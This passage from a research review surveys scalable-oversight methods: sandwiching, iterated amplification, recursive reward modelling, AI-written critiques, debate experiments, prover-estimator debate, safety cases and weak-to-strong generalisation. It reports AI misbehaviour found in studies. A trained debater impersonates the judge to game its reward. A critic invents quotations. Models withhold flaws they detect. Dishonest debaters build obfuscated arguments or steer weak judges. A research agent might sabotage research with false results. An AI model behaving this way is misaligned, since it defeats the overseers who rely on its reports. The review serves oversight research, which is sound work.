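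Even if sandwiching succeeded completely, it would only show that a method works on models that are worse than experts. Cotra argues that such a method has a good chance of working on slightly more capable models too. Suppose it has let non-experts match experts in several fields, at several levels of skill, without using any of the experts' knowledge. Since the method didn't depend on the experts, she sees no particular reason why it should fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

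This argument is good for a small step but weaker for a large one, because a more capable model may also be better at misleading people, and success with weaker models does not show where supervision breaks down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, liked the idea of checking a method with people who are harder to fool, provided that researchers do not try too many times, the system is not too capable, and it does not expect those people to check its answers.

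The condition about repeated attempts is easy to break. Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing the experts' check by luck. If researchers try 20 worthless methods, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Before trusting a method that passed, they would need to test it again on new tasks with new experts.

Finished research that a model has not seen could provide such tasks. Suppose a laboratory has completed 200 drug experiments but not published them. Non-experts supervise a model as it predicts each result, and the laboratory then checks the predictions against its records. The score depends on the experimental results rather than expert opinion, so it can keep rising after the model surpasses the experts. Suppose pharmacologists predict 60% of the results correctly, the model predicts 75% under the non-experts' supervision, and an identical model predicts 85% after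 training on the results of similar experiments. The non-experts' supervision has then produced superhuman work, but the model could have scored at least ten percentage points higher.

Such tasks are limited in number, because a set of results can't be used to test a model that has already trained on it. The method also works better for predictions than for open-ended research. If researchers give a model the question behind an unpublished paper and it reaches a different conclusion, somebody still has to judge whether the model found something better, because the paper only shows what one group found.

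## Can a hard judgement be split into parts that people can make?

Some participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues stopped asking the model which of four options was right and instead asked about each option separately, splitting a question they couldn't judge into four smaller ones. Two proposals from 2018 use the same approach to train AI. In both, a person hands parts of a difficult judgement to AI models, and the finished judgement helps train a more capable model.

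Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel, but the task can be split into smaller judgements. Suppose the novel has 100,000 words. A model cuts it into 100 passages of 1,000 words and summarises each in 100 words. It then groups these summaries into ten batches of 1,000 words and summarises each batch in 100 words. From the ten batch summaries, it writes a final summary of 100 words. One person can judge the final summary against the batch summaries, which total 1,000 words. Other people can judge each earlier summary against the 1,000 words it came from, so nobody has to read the whole novel.

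### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose training a model on answers that a person works out with the help of copies of the same model. They call this iterated amplification, and one cycle goes as follows:

1. A person receives a hard question, such as whether a summary is faithful to a novel.
2. The person puts a smaller question to a copy of the current model, such as what happens in the first ten passages, reads the answer and asks the next question.
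3. After a fixed number of smaller questions, the person answers the original one.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the person's final answer directly, without the smaller questions.

The cycle then repeats with the improved model. At the start, the model's answers are useless, so the person works alone and the model learns only what a person can answer unaided. In later cycles, the person can use the model's answers to work out slightly harder questions, and the model then learns to answer those too. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, so the person doesn't have to help with every training example.

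Suppose the person always asks five smaller questions and the model learns every answer perfectly. After one cycle, the model can do what one person can. In the second cycle, the person has five such helpers, so the answer contains the work of six people. That number rises to 31 in the third cycle and 781 in the fifth.

The person also supplies the goal. One example in the proposal is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting to see how well a design works would take about ten years. Copies of the model can estimate costs, passenger numbers and risks much sooner, but somebody has to decide how much money a more reliable service is worth. The model is supposed to learn these value judgements from how the person combines the smaller answers.

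Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find its position after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, and then where an item starting there would be after 20 more. The model learned these problems almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

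However, a program split the tasks in these experiments, so they don't show whether people can split real ones. Christiano and colleagues think people probably can, because organisations often do better than individuals. The split also doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from their better answers.

### Recursive reward modelling

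In the tested version of iterated amplification, the model imitates an answer that a person has put together. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which the person rates the model's own work instead. The ratings train a reward model, as in ordinary training on human feedback, but the person has help from models that learned simpler tasks in the same way.

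"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Rating a novel takes a long time, so helper models summarise the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can train the helper models with ordinary ratings. A person can use the helper models' reports to rate whole novels. Because the person only has to rate the novels, training can reward one that neither the person nor the helper models could have written.

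The parts have to cover everything that matters to the judgement. If no helper reports on whether a story's plot is original, training won't discourage stale plots and may even encourage them. Leike and colleagues suggest having another model criticise the split and point out what it omits. They leave open whether small mistakes by the helpers lead to larger ones in the models trained with their help, or whether the process can be made to correct itself.

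They also describe the idea in the language of logic. Ordinary training on ratings resembles the search for a solution to

∃x φ(x)

where x is the model's work and φ(x) means that the person finds it good. With one helper, this becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

In the book example, x could be a summary and y an objection to it. A summary is good if it survives every possible objection, and the person only has to judge one objection at a time. More levels of help add more alternations of "there is" and "for every", which allows much harder problems. The comparison assumes that the person judges each pair of summary and objection correctly.

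### Summaries of books the judges had not read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), including Christiano and Leike, trained GPT-3 to summarise real novels much as in the example above. A program cut each book into passages by length. People wrote summaries of some passages and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and reinforcement learning then trained the model to write the kind they preferred. The same model also summarised its own summaries, making the text five to ten times shorter at each level. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had read the whole book before judging its summary.

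For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, ratings that some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events. The model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* started with the 2008 election and left out his childhood and marriage.

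People rated the summaries of whole books lower than the model's work at any single step. This is partly because the judges compared each summary only with the text the model was given at that step. For example, the model saw a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and it reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter, which the model did not see, makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. A judge one level up, who sees only the model's report, would be right to approve a summary that mentions the proposal. The error then passes every later check, although someone who suspected it could trace it back to the original passage.

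Each level of summary can also lose important details. If each of three levels has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has about a 73% chance of reaching the final summary. At 80% per level, the chance is about 51%.

Better work at each level would reduce these losses, but any split of this kind may still lose some information. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter. Two characters may come to resent each other through dozens of small remarks, none important enough to include in the summary of its passage. The summaries could then all be good and still miss the book's main theme. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to choose the split instead of following a fixed rule, but they doubt this would help with a theme spread across so many small details. In iterated amplification, the person could ask a copy of the model to look for signs of resentment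 in every passage, but only if they already suspected that resentment mattered.

### Help from AI-written criticism

Criticism can also make a judgement smaller. A judge who can't find the fault in a summary may still recognise it when a model points it out, and then doesn't need to work out how to divide the judgement into parts.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. People then looked for as many faults as they could in a summary, some alone and others with eight critiques from a model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and the people who wrote them had recorded the flaw they planted.

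| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |

Overall, people who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults, but that alone could mean they accepted whatever the model suggested. The planted flaws are better evidence that the critiques helped, because the people who planted them knew what was wrong. The share of valid criticisms also barely fell. However, the task was easy to supervise, taking people at most about ten minutes, and many of the additional faults were minor.

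Saunders and colleagues also measured whether a model points out all the flaws it can recognise. They had it write two summaries and chose the better one using either its own estimate of whether each contained a flaw or its written critiques of them. People judged whether the flaws named in the critiques were real and serious. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries than choosing by the critiques, and the gap was about the same in larger models. The critiques apparently left out some of what the model could detect about the quality of its summaries.

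If the model recognises a particular flaw and doesn't mention it, this is a problem of alignment in Leike's sense. But the model may have no particular flaw to report. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might guess that a summary is probably bad because the writing style is typical of a careless author. The gap also appeared in a logic puzzle, but on addition and reading comprehension tasks the model's critiques worked better than its estimates.

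### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find errors in programs written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs in these programs and describe each one. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, partly on whether each critique mentioned the known bug. Checking for a known bug is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar complaint is justified.

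CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

The critic also examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. Contractors reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

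CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with its critiques reported fewer of these false or trivial problems than the model did alone, but more than contractors who worked without it. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a bonus for each extra comment, but they did not know which balance was best for training.

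False alarms matter most when the judge can't check them. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic reports 8 of those bugs but also reports bugs in 20 of the 90 sound programs. Only 8 of its 28 reports are right. A reviewer who can test each report can discard the 20 false ones and keep the 8 real bugs, but a reviewer who simply believes the critic will reject 20 sound programs. A model trained on those verdicts will learn to avoid whatever the critic wrongly objects to. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may replace some human biases with new ones. They did not test whether training on judgements made with a critic's help produces a model that programs better, and they left out bugs that are spread over many parts of a program.

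### Criticising the critics

If people can't judge a critique, another critique might help them. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this with 32 graduates on multiple-choice questions. At the first stage, participants answered the questions. At the next, they saw two people's answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. Later participants also saw two of these critiques, and the last group saw critiques of the critiques. In a second experiment, on harder mathematics, the earlier answers and critiques came from Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that was better at the questions than the participants.

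| What the participant did | School mathematics, judging people | Harder mathematics, judging the model |
|---|---|---|
| Answered alone | 66% | 44% |
| Criticised two answers | 83% | 69% |
| Criticised two critiques | 91% | 70% |
| Went one level further | 94% | 66% |

Part of the improvement in the first experiment comes from the extra work. A critique of critiques uses two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five answers. It was right 91% of the time, while a majority vote of five answers was right 82% of the time. So about 9 of the 24 points gained by the critique-of-critiques stage remain when the effort is equal.

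In the second experiment, the model's own answers were right 63% of the time. People who criticised those answers reached 69%, which was better than the people or the model had done alone. The later levels made no clear improvement in mathematics, where the differences were one to three questions out of 64. On a difficult English test, accuracy fell from 67% to 64% and then rose to 72%.

The choice of questions also helped. Wen, Lou and colleagues removed those that the model always got right or always got wrong, so participants often had a right answer to choose from. People most need help with the mistakes that a model makes every time, but both answers and both critiques may contain those mistakes.

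Models gained much less than people from criticising critiques. In tests where two small models had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, Gemma2 9B ended up choosing the right one 42% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 56% of the time.

Training can improve AI critics. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a method that turns human critiques into general criteria. A second model then uses these criteria to grade the critiques a reward model writes. The method improved results on seven tests of reward models, and improved models trained with the resulting rewards. But the criteria come from what people noticed, so it is unclear how much they help with faults people overlook.

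Research is an especially hard case. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared two proposals for machine learning experiments that were identical except for one planted flaw. They missed the flaw in many pairs, and the order of the two proposals affected their choice. They also favoured specific detail and conventional practice, even where these contained the flaw. The models would probably do worse on real proposals, because a real reviewer has no flawless copy to compare against and may face several connected weaknesses. Some choices between designs can only be settled by running both experiments.

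### When the parts still need judgement

Joe Carlsmith doubts that help of this kind can make up for a large gap in knowledge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he imagines a huge team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, trying to evaluate new string theory research. He thinks they would be badly placed to do it even if somebody split the work into many small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. Human string theorists might be in the same position if AI produced superhuman string theory.

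This is an intuition that nobody has tested by experiment. It is persuasive because a bigger team doesn't necessarily understand more. A worker could ask a model what a technical term means, but would then have to judge whether the explanation was right and whether the paper used the term properly. That judgement might take years of study, and cutting the paper into smaller pieces doesn't change that. Sandwiching could test the claim by having physicists plant errors in papers and non-physicists look for them with AI help. Carlsmith also notes that his own aim, AI research at the level of the best human experts, is substantially easier to evaluate than superhuman work.

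Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will be fuzzy tasks themselves. To decide whether a new model is scheming, for example, a judge may have to say how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Experts may disagree about that, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. The 2018 proposals assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. The parts are also difficult to combine when the evidence for them is correlated.

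They think splitting still helps as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

That condition may be too weak, because mistakes about the parts add up. Suppose people judge a research paper correctly 60% of the time. They then split the judgement into five parts and judge each part correctly 90% of the time. If one mistake is enough to spoil the result and the mistakes are independent, the combined judgement is right only 59% of the time, so the split doesn't help even though each part is much easier than the whole. With 95% accuracy on each part, it would be right 77% of the time. The book summaries had the same problem, since the model did better at every step than on the whole book. The standard set by Christiano and colleagues is more useful, because it requires the combined answer to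 be better than the one a model would give alone.

If three people who make unrelated mistakes judge each part and the majority decides, accuracy on a part rises from 90% to about 97%, and accuracy on the whole from 59% to about 87%. But voting doesn't remove mistakes that people share. Suppose physicists in 1880 had judged an essay on light by splitting it into parts, and one part was whether a wave needs a medium to travel through. That question is far easier than whether a whole theory of light is correct, but nearly all of them would have got it wrong.

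## Does a debate between AI systems help a weaker judge?

Splitting a hard judgement can leave people with more parts than they have time to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose letting an opposing AI model pick the part that matters. Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to defend their own answer and attack the other's. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most useful true information. Training rewards each model for winning, and a win for one is a loss for the other. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate.

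The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and training should teach both models to be honest. The models choose what to argue and may agree, so the rules don't require either one to defend a falsehood. Most experiments, however, assign one debater the wrong answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with counting prime numbers. Suppose a human judge asks two models, Alice and Bob, how many primes there are up to one million. The right answer is 78,498, but Alice answers 78,499. The judge can't count that far but can add, and can test whether a single number is prime. When Bob objects, Alice has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same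 way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about one number, and the judge tests it. The judge has then settled a question about a million numbers with about 20 sums and one test.

Debates about everyday questions are supposed to narrow in the same way. If Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Alice might object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob might reply that an express service takes two weeks. Each debater has already picked its strongest line of argument, so the judge only has to settle the point about the passport.

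### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues work out how much a debate could add by replacing the person with a simple program, H, that can do only a moderate amount of work. Formally, H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If H can check a proposed answer, it can settle the problems in the class NP. With a debate, it can settle every question q whose answer has the form

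∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, Alice can make an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies, whatever they are, so that H finally decides in her favour. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the problems that can be settled this way make up the class PSPACE, which researchers believe is far larger than NP. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A beginner can't tell this from the board, but can find out by watching two perfect players finish the game and counting the score.

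The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes, that the judge applies its rule without error, and that any fact the debaters reveal is genuine. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and they worry that people tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer the debate towards the points on which a judge makes systematic errors.

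The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that had learned to recognise a digit from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 48.2% when it saw four. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though it counted as losing if any of the nine lies succeeded. When the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. The players were search programs that could not fake a pixel, so the experiment tested a judge that lacked information but had a reliable way to get some of it.

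### Experiments with a hidden text

The first successful experiments with language worked in much the same way. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that Bowman and colleagues also used, and only the debaters could read the story. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hired people as debaters, some of them from New York University's debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. More skilled debaters made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, which is encouraging for debate if AI systems are going to become more persuasive.

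In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo acted as the debaters. People answered 60% of the questions correctly alone and 88% after reading a debate, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models. Weaker models also judged more accurately with a debate, though less accurately than people. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

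In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, which made consultancy too easy for debate to beat. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) therefore used a better calibrated judge and stronger forms of consultancy. Training a model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, while training it to persuade without an opponent was less useful.

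These judges could have understood the story if they had been given it. A genuine quotation can settle a question about a story, and a dishonest debater cannot produce another genuine quotation that contradicts it. But a person judging a superhuman proof may have every line of it and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) compared the two situations on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and university-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

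Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. On the tasks with a hidden text, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the text worked better still. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 became somewhat more accurate with a debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself, did better alone.

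Debate looked more useful when a model chose its own answer. Without an opponent, the model convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so rewarding it for the judge's approval would have reinforced its mistakes. When another model argued against it, the judge noticed many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

That evidence dates from 2024, and the models it tested are now far behind the best. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. The score in the last column averages the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy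 on wrong ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

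The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3.5-35B scored 13 percentage points higher than Qwen3-4B when each worked alone but still didn't help it, so a wide gap in ability was not enough. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. The critic typically named an input on which the program would fail, which the judge could try for itself. Judges in these pairs accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions.

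Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and neither condition was met in the last two, so nobody knows whether meeting only one would be enough. The critic could also agree with the proposer, so the setup was closer to a review than a contest.

People may react to debate differently from models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked members of the public to choose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic aircraft policy in the 1970s. About half started with a false belief about the subject. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but was about 50% after consultancy.

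Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs here, but it did not make people reliable. The percentages fit 92 participants, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If 92 people answered by tossing coins, at least 53 would be right about one time in eleven. Groups did better when their members voted and more confident votes counted for more, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

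In the same study, debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy, and they are a poor stand-in for a person judging work beyond human ability. More troublingly, when three copies of one model discussed a debate, a judge who alone held the right view gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view corrected it only 18% of the time. Voudouris expects juries to help only when their members make different mistakes, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

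### Training models to debate

All but one of these experiments asked models to debate without training them to win. But the 2018 proposal is about training, which is also how a model learns to exploit its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who argued that her solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

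When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, the judge remained accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Staying near the peak matters because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

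The peak rose only a little, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training on the judge's opinion.

This success depended on limiting Bob to short critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate because the judge favored longer critiques. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to him brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge.

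Another of their tests is relevant to whether lies are harder to tell than to refute. They trained Bob on the right answers, and he learned to recognise correct solutions. But when they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. A critic can therefore recognise the correct solution and still fail to convince a weaker judge.

It is also unclear how much the contest between the AI systems helps the judge. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. But selecting the most effective critiques added almost nothing, and a further round of replies made results worse on formal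 proofs. Elasky and colleagues found that replies made no difference. In theory, most of debate's power comes from many rounds of argument, but most of the measured benefit comes from a single critique, much like those CriticGPT writes.

The experiments of 2026 therefore strengthen the case that debate can help judges who lack skill, at least on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On these tasks a critic can often point to a definite error, such as a wrong step or a failing input. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit from training on fuzzy tasks, where the objections may be as hard to judge as the answer.

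### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Bob could recount any part of the range, so he always knew which of Alice's figures was wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe debates in which the honest debater can't find the error. They ran debates between people and found ways to stop several tricks, such as using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later. They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a fatal error that nobody has a practical way to locate.

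Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, but Alice claims that it is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. Bob knows she is wrong from a quick test that doesn't reveal the factors, but the judge doesn't understand that test and trusts only division. Alice therefore splits her claim into two parts, that nothing in the lower half of the range divides the number and that nothing in the upper half does. One of these is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factorise the number, which could take longer than the age of the universe, so he has to guess. Each guess halves the range, and after about 1,000 guesses he is left with one candidate that almost certainly doesn't divide the number, so Alice wins.

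Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, so questioning her more closely would not expose the error. The judge also can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because if the number really were prime, an honest Alice would offer the same argument and Bob would be equally unable to fault it. Barnes and Christiano thought this might seriously limit iterated amplification as well as debate, since both rely on splitting a question into parts.

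The 2018 theorem avoids the difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version in which the honest debater needs only moderate computing power and still wins against an opponent with far more. But the honest debater must be able to work through the whole argument in steps small enough for the judge. For a question that took an AI system years of learning to answer, that argument could be far too long to write down.

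### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest critic no longer has to find the flaw. In outline, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims that would establish it.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
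3. Alice says where Bob's probabilities are too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with one of the disputed claims, which Alice splits again, until the judge can check what is left.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and Bob knows that exactly one is false but not which. He can give each step a 99.9% probability of being true. If we treat the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. Alice has to show that some of Bob's estimates are wrong, but she doesn't know where the error is either. His estimates are right on average, so she gains nothing by disputing steps at random.

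The same reply can defeat an honest prover. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, but Bob can't verify them and again gives each a 99.9% chance of being true, which again puts the conclusion at 37%. Each estimate is now too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for Alice to win on.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps must not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. An argument that needs only 900 of its 1,000 steps to be true is stable, because it is practically certain to succeed if each step is 99.9% likely to be true. Their own example is a proposed change to a computer program. Alice must supply enough tests that together make it likely the code works, even if Bob doubts that any single test is sufficient evidence.

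Under this condition, an honest prover beats any dishonest estimator if it can split the claim into stable parts that it can solve. An honest estimator beats a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computing as the prover, even when the argument is obfuscated and unstable. The procedure rejects true claims that have no stable argument. This is safe, but training would not reward some correct work, so the developer could still lose some of the model's capability.

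How much debate helps therefore depends largely on how many important questions have stable arguments. A long mathematical proof usually isn't stable, because one false step ruins it, though a proof checker can deal with that case. Research conclusions that rest on several independent experiments may be more stable. Irving adds, in reply to a reader, that the prover must also know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. He thinks later oversight experiments have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so the absence of such arguments from the results above is little reassurance. The AI Security Institute, where he works, lists improvements to debate as an open research problem and regards every existing version as insufficient in some way.

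### What a safety case would have to establish

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest and keeps training it while it is in use.

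The argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest once in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

To support the claim about skill, the company would have to show that training had explored the agent's options thoroughly, including any the agent preferred not to try. A high win rate is not enough, since two copies of a model can each win half their debates whether they argue well or badly. In the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, accuracy levelled off below what training on the right answers achieved, and the researchers don't know why.

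The link between winning and honesty is the weakest part at present. To establish it, researchers would have to run debates in which trained models try hard to mislead human judges, including with obfuscated arguments, on difficult questions with known answers. The exact aim of the training also matters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves, with an example, that debate can produce many wrong verdicts if each debater only minimises its worst-case loss. In that example, debate produces few wrong verdicts if each debater instead minimises its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best strategy available to it.

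No experiment described here followed a debate-trained model into real use, so there is no comparable evidence about whether such a model stays honest. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training to keep it honest, so the company would have to keep paying for debates and judges. Safety engineers might also want work on the safety case to start earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment mostly try to justify a system after it has been built, whereas engineers in established industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

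Because the claim allows for some errors, such an agent could be used only for some kinds of work. Buhl and colleagues mainly consider low-stakes settings, in which a few bad actions can't cause severe harm. If an agent writes 1,000 reports on small experiments and ten are false, later work may expose them before they do much damage. The same error rate would be unacceptable if a company used one of the reports to decide whether to release its next model.

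## Can a weak supervisor bring out what a stronger model knows?

Debate, criticism and task splitting are meant to make a judge's verdicts more accurate. Other researchers accept that the verdicts will contain errors and look for ways to train a model that is more accurate than the verdicts it learns from. This may be possible if the model already learned in pretraining what a correct proof or a safe program looks like, because the judge's labels then only need to show the model which part of its knowledge to use.

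Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study this at OpenAI before superhuman systems exist. They put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples. Some of these labels will be wrong.
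2. Train a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, which stands for everything the large model could do on the task.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three results:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

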